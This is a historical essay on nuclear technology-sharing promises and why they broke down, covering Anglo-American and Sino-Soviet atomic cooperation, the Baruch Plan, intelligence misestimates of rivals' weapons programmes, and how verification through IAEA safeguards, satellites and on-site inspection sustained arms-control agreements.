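Britain was at first ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. In July 1941 its MAUD committee of scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and might take as little as two years. That October Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took about two months to reply, and the programmes stayed separate. After Pearl Harbor the United States spent sums that Britain could not match, and by late 1942 its programme, the Manhattan Project, was moving from laboratories to factories.

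Before the factories were built, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior wartime science official, wanted to settle how much to tell the British. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2012) describes his letter of 14 December 1942 to Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. Conant thought the only reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the war. Britain was not producing plutonium or enriched uranium, so he saw no point in telling it how. He expected Canada to withhold heavy water, which some reactors need, and worried more about losing uranium ore, but he still favored restricting information because secrets would be easier to keep. He and Bush also suspected the British were thinking of their scientific and commercial standing after the war.

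American officials cut the flow of information to Britain early in 1943, even though both governments feared a German bomb. Churchill (1943), in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, complained that the War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". Hopkins promised an answer in March and again in April, according to the State Department's *List of papers*.

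By the middle of the year Churchill had won Roosevelt over, against the wishes of Bush and Conant. On 19 August 1943 the two leaders signed the secret Quebec Agreement. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it on anyone else or passing on information about it. Churchill let Roosevelt decide what industrial and commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. The agreement promised "full and effective interchange" of research between scientists working on the same part of the project. For the design and running of large plants, it allowed only "ad hoc arrangements" that would help finish the bomb sooner (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943).

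Britain most needed to know about the large plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the weaker rule to withhold engineering details, as his biographer Robert Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article. British scientists did important work at Los Alamos and learned a good deal about plutonium there, but almost none of them saw the Hanford plant that made it. One of the British scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy, so Conant had been right to worry about secrecy.

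The United States did keep the Quebec Agreement's requirement to get Britain's consent before using the atomic bomb. Britain agreed to its use against Japan before the first one was dropped, according to the State Department's published records.

### A promise that Congress had not seen

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, agreeing that full atomic collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt had not consulted his atomic advisers. Bush learned of the president's postwar plans in a meeting that Churchill's scientific adviser also attended, which made it awkward to object. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, he complained that Roosevelt had thought the matter "only part way through".

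After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the officials responsible for atomic policy could not find an authenticated copy of the note. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. They sent a photograph, which appears in the American records as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Roosevelt's own copy was among his papers.

In November 1945 President Truman signed a third promise, a one-page memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". Gordon Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy specialist, later recounted in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that negotiators tried to turn the memorandum into a proper agreement, but the United Nations Charter required members to register their treaties. Registration would have made the agreement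 public, and American officials feared that this would upset the upcoming talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain had also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans hesitated to help build them in a country so exposed to attack.

Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to American help with them. Truman replied that the agreement's promise of "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed it.

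On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It barred officials from giving any foreign country "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of material for them. It made no exception for Britain, because almost nobody in Congress knew that the United States had promised Britain anything. Churchill later said that he showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement in 1952, and that McMahon told him the Act would not have existed if Congress had seen it. The British government published the text only in 1954 (UK Parliament, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, 1943).

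Congress did not know about the wartime promises to Britain when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That explains the act's wording better than it explains the end of sharing. Truman knew about the promises, and he had refused Attlee's main request months before he signed the act. The act mostly made the refusal hard to reverse, since a president could no longer change the policy alone. Telling Congress about the promises might not have saved the arrangement either. When Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper learned in 1947 that the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over the use of American bombs, they were "very disturbed" and pressed the government to remove the veto, according to a State Department record.

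Britain's written case was also weaker than it sounded. The opening lines of the Quebec Agreement justified the joint project by the needs of "the present War", and the agreement left the president to decide how postwar industrial and commercial benefits would be shared. Arneson later wrote that the agreement's sole object had been to finish the bomb quickly for wartime safety. The Hyde Park note clearly applied to peacetime, but it was a private understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill, and Roosevelt had since died.

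Britain's one means of pressure was uranium ore. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally, and Britain, which had no plants running, piled up ore that the American programme needed. In January 1948 the two governments and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with an informal *modus vivendi*. Most of the ore went to the United States, and Britain lost its veto. In return Britain received information in nine agreed areas, though Arneson admits that even there Washington was less forthcoming than the British wanted. Later that year Lewis Strauss, then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, raised the alarm over his "discovery" that Britain was working on atomic weapons. Bush told the defence secretary in *British Plutonium Production* that the British had kept to the January arrangements.

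### Why sharing came back in 1958

In January 1947 a committee of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. They feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe again and that Britain would no longer count as a great power, and they resented the end of atomic cooperation with the Americans. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States exploded a far more powerful thermonuclear device, which put Britain years behind again.

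The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, revived talks about a joint programme, but Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended them before sharing resumed. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 had a much larger effect. It implied that Soviet rockets could soon reach American cities, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower within days to suggest that the two countries pool their efforts. On 25 October, at the end of Macmillan's visit to Washington, Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the McMahon Act.

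Britain first successfully tested a hydrogen bomb on 8 November 1957, two weeks after Eisenhower's promise, so the test cannot have caused the promise. But it mattered in Congress, which amended the law in 1958 to let the US government share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. Britain was the only ally that qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It is still in force and lets them exchange designs, nuclear materials and equipment.

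Eisenhower had long thought the McMahon Act unfair to Britain, so Sputnik probably changed what Congress would accept more than it changed his mind. Race pressure usually weakens arms limits, but here it strengthened cooperation between allies. The Soviet advance made the United States more willing to help Britain, which was now useful against the Soviet Union. However, Britain had already shown that it could develop nuclear weapons without American help.

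### A sample bomb for China

On 15 October 1957, ten days before Eisenhower made his promise to Macmillan, the Soviet Union signed a secret accord with China. The Soviets agreed to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, sell equipment for enriching uranium, provide sample missiles and help design a test site. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) used Chinese archives, Russian documents and interviews to reconstruct what happened to the accord.

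Shen and Xia attribute Moscow's offer to Khrushchev's problems at home. In June 1957 senior colleagues tried to remove him from the leadership. Mao Zedong backed him when the attempt failed, and within weeks Moscow agreed to negotiate, after years of being evasive about weapons. Shen and Xia strongly believe that Khrushchev made the decision himself to repay Mao, but they infer this from the sequence of events and cite no record in which he says so.

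Even at its best, Soviet help with China's nuclear programme had limits. Soviet experts could each lecture only on the part of a 1951 bomb design they had been responsible for, and some feared punishment for revealing too much. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's weapons programme, thought Moscow was supplying outdated equipment to stay well ahead. But the help was large, with more than a thousand Soviet specialists working in the Chinese nuclear ministry according to one of its vice ministers, or 640 according to Russian sources.

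In August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, without telling Moscow beforehand. Khrushchev still publicly offered China nuclear protection. During the same crisis an American Sidewinder missile, fired by a Taiwanese aircraft, landed in China without exploding. China took months to give it to the Soviet Union, and the heat-seeking sensor was missing when it arrived.

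Soviet officials then stalled on sending the model bomb. They asked China to build a special storeroom, judged it insecure, approved an improved version, and still sent nothing. According to one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year while officials waited for an order.

### Why Khrushchev kept the bomb back

In a letter dated 20 June 1959, Soviet leaders refused to send China the sample bomb (Wilson Center, *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, 1959). They said they were close to a test ban with the United States and Britain, and that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned of the bomb. They added that China did not need the design yet because it would take at least two years to produce material for a weapon. They said they would review the matter then, and that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect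 China in the meantime.

The test-ban talks cannot fully explain the stalling, which seems to have begun before or around the time they opened on 31 October 1958. But they were more than a pretext. In 1956 Moscow had already held back from helping China with missiles while it was proposing a test ban. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing, recalled that in 1958 China did not answer a Soviet request to support a ban. As the letter pointed out, a Chinese test soon after a treaty was signed would also have given the West a reason to abandon the treaty.

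Distrust of Mao better explains the timing, if that distrust came from his actions over Taiwan. The Soviets were already familiar with his talk of surviving a nuclear war. According to a Wilson Center publication, China's ambassador told a Soviet official early in 1955 that China could withstand 100 million casualties. In November 1957 Mao shocked Khrushchev by saying that if half of mankind died, the other half would live under socialism. Yet the aid continued for another year. After the Jinmen crisis, Khrushchev could see that China might draw the Soviet Union into a war with the United States, and he told his atomic minister that the model must be reconsidered.

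There is less direct evidence for the third reason, fear of a nuclear neighbour. The historian Victor Gobarev argued that Khrushchev came to see that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Khrushchev's circle did conclude that unless relations improved, China should master atomic technology "the later the better". But an earlier worry is enough to explain that view. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, Khrushchev had been reluctant from the start because a Chinese bomb would erode Soviet superiority within the communist bloc. That worry probably explains the limits on Soviet help throughout, but much less of the decision of June 1959.

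All three worries mattered more once Khrushchev had defeated his opponents and no longer needed Mao's backing. He withdrew Soviet help gradually. Moscow had sold China naval technology that February, and in September it approved sending six more defence specialists. The two leaderships quarrelled openly in October 1959, and by 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist had left the Chinese nuclear industry, taking important blueprints with them.

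When the Soviet Union withdrew its help, only nine of the thirty nuclear projects it had promised China were complete. China named its bomb project "596" after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959, and aimed to have a stock of bombs within eight years. It tested one on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal slowed the programme considerably but may have strengthened Mao's determination. Mao told colleagues in July 1960 that if Khrushchev had handed over the technology, "it would have been a difficult debt to repay".

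### What the weaker partner can do

Breaking an arms limit usually takes time. Japan needed years to design and build *Yamato*, and the Soviet Union needed months to prepare its 1961 tests. But a state can break a promise to share technology just by stopping shipments, as Khrushchev's officials did when they held back some railway wagons.

When a state breaks a promise to share technology, its partner finds out almost immediately because the documents and equipment do not arrive. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good detection protects an agreement if the cheater has enough to lose. Britain and China easily detected their allies' breaches but had little to withhold in return. Britain used uranium to obtain a partial settlement in 1948. China could withdraw its political support, which Khrushchev had needed badly in 1957 but needed much less by 1959. Neither could retaliate by withholding secrets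 that the stronger state wanted. China had made its own technical promises to Moscow, and Nie advised in July 1960 that it keep them "to the letter".

After their allies stopped sharing, Britain and China built their own bombs. Britain took less than six years from its decision in January 1947, and China took a little over five from the Soviet letter. Their allies could not take back what British and Chinese scientists had already learned. Both ambitions predated the cut-offs. Britain had announced its reactors before the McMahon Act, and Mao had meant from the beginning to turn Soviet civilian help into a weapons programme. But the cut-offs did remove whatever influence the stronger state had. A secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing called the decision to withhold the model bomb a "blunder", because it came too late to stop China and left Moscow without leverage.

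### The bargain that nobody made

While Washington was cutting off Britain, it offered to share atomic technology with the whole world, on conditions. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities, inspect and license the rest, and spread knowledge of peaceful uses. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stockpile in stages, only after each stage of control was working. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would give up the stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

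Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a draft convention that reversed the order. States would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all of them, finished and unfinished, within three months. Each state would pass laws to punish violations, and a committee would organise the exchange of scientific information. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) says the plan he was answering gave the United States total control over nuclear research and production, which is an exaggeration because the authority would have been international.

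The Soviet objection still had merit. The United States would have kept its bombs and expertise through most of the process, while inspectors learned where Soviet industry was and stopped Soviet scientists from catching up. Washington and its friends also had a large majority in the United Nations, so without a veto Moscow would have depended on their good faith. From Moscow's point of view, it was reasonable to ask the only country that had bombs, and had used them, to give them up first.

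The American objection was at least as strong. Gromyko's draft provided for no international inspectors, so the United States would have destroyed its weapons without knowing whether anyone else was making them. OSTI, the U.S. Energy Department's information office, points out that American forces were also demobilising fast while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

Soviet diplomats knew their position looked weak. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the delegation, wrote in October that it seemed to oppose verification altogether, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. The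 proposal was a real concession, but it did not settle which side would have to act first.

Whether disarmament or inspection came first, one side would have been exposed partway through. If the Americans disarmed before inspections worked, a hidden Soviet programme could have overtaken them. If the Soviet Union let inspectors in first, it would have given up the race while the Americans were still armed. Baruch's stages were meant to reduce this danger, but the Americans would have given up their stockpile only in the last stage.

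Better sequencing might not have helped, because Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further. The United States went on enlarging its arsenal, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Some forty years after the talks, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

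## How often was the feared breakthrough real?

The United States had an atomic monopoly to bargain with in 1946 partly because it had spent the war racing a German bomb project that barely existed. Historians can compare what officials believed a rival was doing with what it was actually doing, both for that scare and for several later ones.

### The German bomb

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). In June of that year, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as good as his own, and his conclusion also supported his request for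 a faster American programme.

He was right about the physicists but wrong about their government. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), reports that in Berlin that same month, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the project's physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and that Hitler decided against a crash programme. The Americans began building in earnest at the same time.

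By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear project was making no real progress. British agents could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of factories. General Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while any doubt remained. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy", and in June he told some of them that it had been in a race.

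The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the Allied armies across Europe to seize German nuclear research. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even on reactors. He later recalled in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* that this discovery came eight months before the first American test.

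The American project went on regardless. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no race. Bush had already told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the emphasis of the work would shift if the United States meant to use the bomb on Japan. Fear of Germany explains why the Americans hurried in 1942, but not why they carried on after 1944.

### Five hundred bombers, then five hundred missiles

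At an air display in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Soviet Bison bombers flying past. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The official American estimate in 1956 was that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the estimate of 500 Soviet bombers in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. Analysts worked from the floor space of the Moscow factory and an American formula for how quickly aircraft plants increase production. They also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack a long list of American targets. American planners reckoned this would take about 500 bombers, so evidence that pointed to 500 seemed to confirm the assumption.

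Economists at the CIA then studied the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They found planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten, so the Soviet Union was making about half as many as forecast.

The argument was still going on when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Analysts dropped the high bomber forecast, and in November they predicted 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow rushed. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

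Later forecasts were lower but still far too high. The table compares the American estimate approved in February 1960, which covered launchers, with the figures analysts worked out afterwards.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

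The first Soviet missile used super-cold fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts did not know this and took the continuing test flights as a sign that wide deployment would follow.

Two new sources ended the argument over the missile gap. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the West, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax.

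In September 1961 American analysts cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (U.S. State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961). Belfield and Ruhl repeat a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence adviser, that the estimate gave exactly four launchers, but that figure comes from later analysis. The new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was accurate. The Air Force still argued that the Soviets had about 50 launchers in 1961, partly because it thought an "aggressive foreign policy" implied a large missile force.

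The gap was partly real. The same analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so the danger to America's allies there was about as great as claimed.

The missile scare largely coincided with the nuclear test halt of 1958 to 1961, and the United States was not the first to resume testing. But Eisenhower's government may not have believed the scare, since his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap. Khrushchev, who ended the halt, must have known how few missiles he had.

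### Breakthroughs that came early

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came earlier than they expected. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 the CIA's analysts expected it between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, and, according to the National Security Archive, again three days before Truman announced the test.

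The analysts' reasoning depended on uranium. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and Western export controls were supposed to keep it short of equipment. But a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the entire American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments implied as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts discounted this evidence and trusted the surveys.

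The CIA based its estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb would work. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had given them much more information, but the CIA did not believe that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project had helped.

According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton thinks American intelligence did well against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and badly against the Soviet Union because nobody did. The lack of central control may explain why the Bitterfeld reports had so little influence. But even with that control, Groves was not quick to accept good news about Germany.

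Iraq is the best-known later case. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, much of which Western governments had missed. Part of it used calutrons, a type of electromagnetic machine used in the Manhattan Project that few people expected anyone to build again. Iraq had not made enough material for a bomb, but it was much further along than outsiders had thought.

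### Why the estimates went wrong

Secrecy makes every estimate less reliable, especially when an analyst has to prove that something is absent. Before the satellites, CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they had seen no trace of such a workforce. The Air Force answered that spy planes had not covered most of the country. No one could rule out hidden missiles without photographing nearly every possible launch site.

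CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that many analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring disaster, while they thought an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". They had also recently seen that underestimates could hurt analysts themselves. The CIA office that missed the 1949 test closed the following year, and critics cited that failure more than any other.

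Institutions also had a stake in the estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures for Soviet bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. The CIA had counted six tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took up the charge.

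The low Army and Navy figures were closer to the truth, but their analysts were not necessarily more honest, because they too were arguing for their own budgets.

Assuming that a rival thinks as we do led to both overestimates and underestimates. Compton overestimated the Germans because he supposed they would do what he would have done. The CIA underestimated Stalin because it supposed his scientists would need as long as America's had. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German estimates of India and Argentina, found the same pattern. In 1965 British analysts thought India could test a nuclear device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which, according to the study, overstated its progress. Later, because of their attention to China's bomb, they expected India to build weapons mainly in response to China or Pakistan, and so gave no warning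 of its first nuclear explosion in May 1974. American and British analysts also assumed that India would honour its promises about foreign-supplied equipment, but it used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided.

Governments hide both their weaknesses and their strengths from one another. In February 1959, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. Ten years earlier, Stalin had kept his first atomic bomb secret because he feared provoking an American build-up. His fear was justified, because after Truman revealed the test, American officials drew up NSC 68, a 1950 report that called for a huge increase in military spending.

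A more disputed claim is that Soviet engineers doctored the radio signals from tests of their 1960s and 1970s missiles so that Americans would underestimate the missiles' accuracy. Epstein (1982) argued this in *Disinformation*, a magazine essay, but admitted that intelligence officials had debated it for nearly a decade without agreeing. Some of his other evidence now looks unreliable. He treated an FBI source code-named Tophat as a Soviet plant, but Tophat was Dmitri Polyakov, whom the Soviet Union executed as a traitor in 1988.

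### No error rate

The known cases include large errors of both kinds.

| Feared advance | American or Allied belief | What existed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | Possible in 1943 | A modest research programme | Too high |
| Japanese battleships, 1938 | About 45,000 tons | Over 60,000 tons | Too low |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Most likely in mid-1953 | Test in August 1949 | Too low |
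| Soviet intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers | 4 | Too high |
| Soviet anti-satellite lasers, 1985 | Able to attack satellites | Lasers like those on sale in the West | Too high |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, 1990 | Small and slow | Large and mostly secret | Too low |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, 2003 | Active | None | Too high |

These cases were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. People remember them because the mistakes were large and had consequences. Few historians study correct forecasts, and some errors must still be secret.

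Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes. He reported on the political science site Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, and he calls the 2003 exaggeration of Iraq's weapons a major exception.

These figures are reassuring about routine estimates, but they don't show how far to trust a warning about a rival's breakthrough, because many of the estimates concern countries that are doing very little and are easy to get right. The comparison of India and Argentina found that agencies did not habitually inflate the danger unless they expected an arms race. The evidence for that exception comes only from India, and analysts of Argentina's rivalry with Brazil showed no such tendency. Still, a government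 that feels race pressure is relying on its analysts when they seem most likely to exaggerate.

### Can a false alarm start a real race?

Belfield and Ruhl argue that leading American experts of two generations rushed to beat a rival who was not in fact ahead, and that some of them came to see this as a terrible mistake. They also argue that without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built a bomb so quickly. They don't blame the scientists of 1942, who they say were "surely right" to push ahead given how little they knew, and they don't think every sprint is a mistake.

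Their argument is strongest on the atomic bomb. Stalin ordered his crash programme in August 1945, the month the United States used its first bombs, and Soviet scientists worked partly from stolen American designs. The largely imaginary race against Germany thus led to an arms race with the Soviet Union. Without that first race, other countries would probably still have built atomic weapons, but later.

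The missile gap is weaker evidence. The scare hurried American missiles into service, but Soviet engineers were already designing their second-generation missile in 1958, before the United States had deployed any intercontinental missiles. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's work from the 1970s, which concluded that the United States did not start the arms race with Moscow. American missiles did not start the Soviet build-up, though they may have made it larger or faster.

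Ignoring a real threat can also do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that p is the chance that a rival is really close, L is the loss if it gets there first, and C is the burden of a sprint that would prevent that loss. A sprint is worthwhile when p is greater than C divided by L. With invented figures of 100 for L and 4 for C, a 5 percent chance would justify a sprint. Many scientists in 1942 would have put the chance of a German bomb well above that, and the loss could hardly have been larger.

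But C has to include more than money. If a sprint would also frighten the rival into racing, or destroy an agreement that was holding it back, C might be 30, and a 5 percent suspicion would no longer be enough to justify one. The analysts who thought an overestimate would bring only "over insurance" left this out, and they rarely considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones.

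A government can also spend money on finding out more before it commits to a sprint. Eisenhower approved the Corona satellites in February 1958, but the first usable photographs came from the fourteenth attempt, in August 1960. About a year later, satellite photographs settled the dispute over the missile gap, which had lasted since 1957. By then the United States had paid for much of its response to the gap.

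## What kind of verification kept agreements alive?

The satellites that ended the missile-gap scare later helped the superpowers limit their missiles, because each side could count the other's without permission. Such counts are useful only if detecting a violation and responding to it takes less time than the cheater needs to break out.

### Eight kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has quantified this rule. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which takes up about half a litre. For uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the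 metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary paired these estimates with goals for how quickly inspectors should notice missing material.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or similar compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
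| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency's rule was that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but the first row does not meet it. By the agency's own figures, monthly visits would not be enough for plutonium metal, because a state that removed it the day after an inspection could finish the parts before the inspectors came back. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* examines this problem. The conversion times are a worst case, though, because they assume that the state has already built its workshops, tested its methods and made the rest of the bomb, which few states have done.

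Inspectors also have to look in the right place. Before 1991 they regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with reforms that produced the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a state reports on more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, and opens more sites to inspectors.

Negotiators designed the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make the uranium for one bomb. Iran gave up enough centrifuges and enriched uranium to lengthen that time from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left anyway in May 2018, because President Trump objected to what the deal did not cover and to when its limits would end.

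### What satellites could count

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze the number and types of their long-range missiles and bombers. The proposal failed because the Soviets refused American demands to inspect missile and space-launch sites. Eight years later the two governments signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I), which included no inspections. Alongside the ABM Treaty, an interim agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them.

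Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference between 1964 and 1972 to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe partly disagree, arguing that the missiles had become easier to recognise. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its missiles. By the early 1970s it was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from a few well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily separate the two programmes.

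Both explanations are probably right. American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites in 1964, so satellites cannot be the whole explanation, but nobody could have seen the new silos without them. A simpler obstacle was also that the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had more launchers than the United States.

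The SALT I interim agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could see. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides went on to fit several to each missile. The agreement was easy to verify partly because it left out warheads, the hardest thing to check. Both governments kept to it after it expired in 1977 while they worked on a successor.

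### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites could not adequately monitor the missiles banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which were small, rode on mobile launchers and could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. Soviet officials refused because they thought the Americans would use the visits to study weapons that the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors could also have entered plants that held secrets about radar and stealth technology. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended doing without inspections.

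From 1986 the Americans proposed watching one production plant closely instead. Under the final treaty, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The inspectors at Votkinsk measured any container leaving the plant that was big enough to hold an SS-20. They then X-rayed enough of the missile to tell the two types apart, but not enough to reveal how the SS-25 worked.

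Soviet leaders had also grown less worried about the danger of inspections. Memoirs and Politburo papers indicate that they came to think the military objected to inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The Soviets had also kept foreigners away from the lasers at Sary Shagan partly out of embarrassment.

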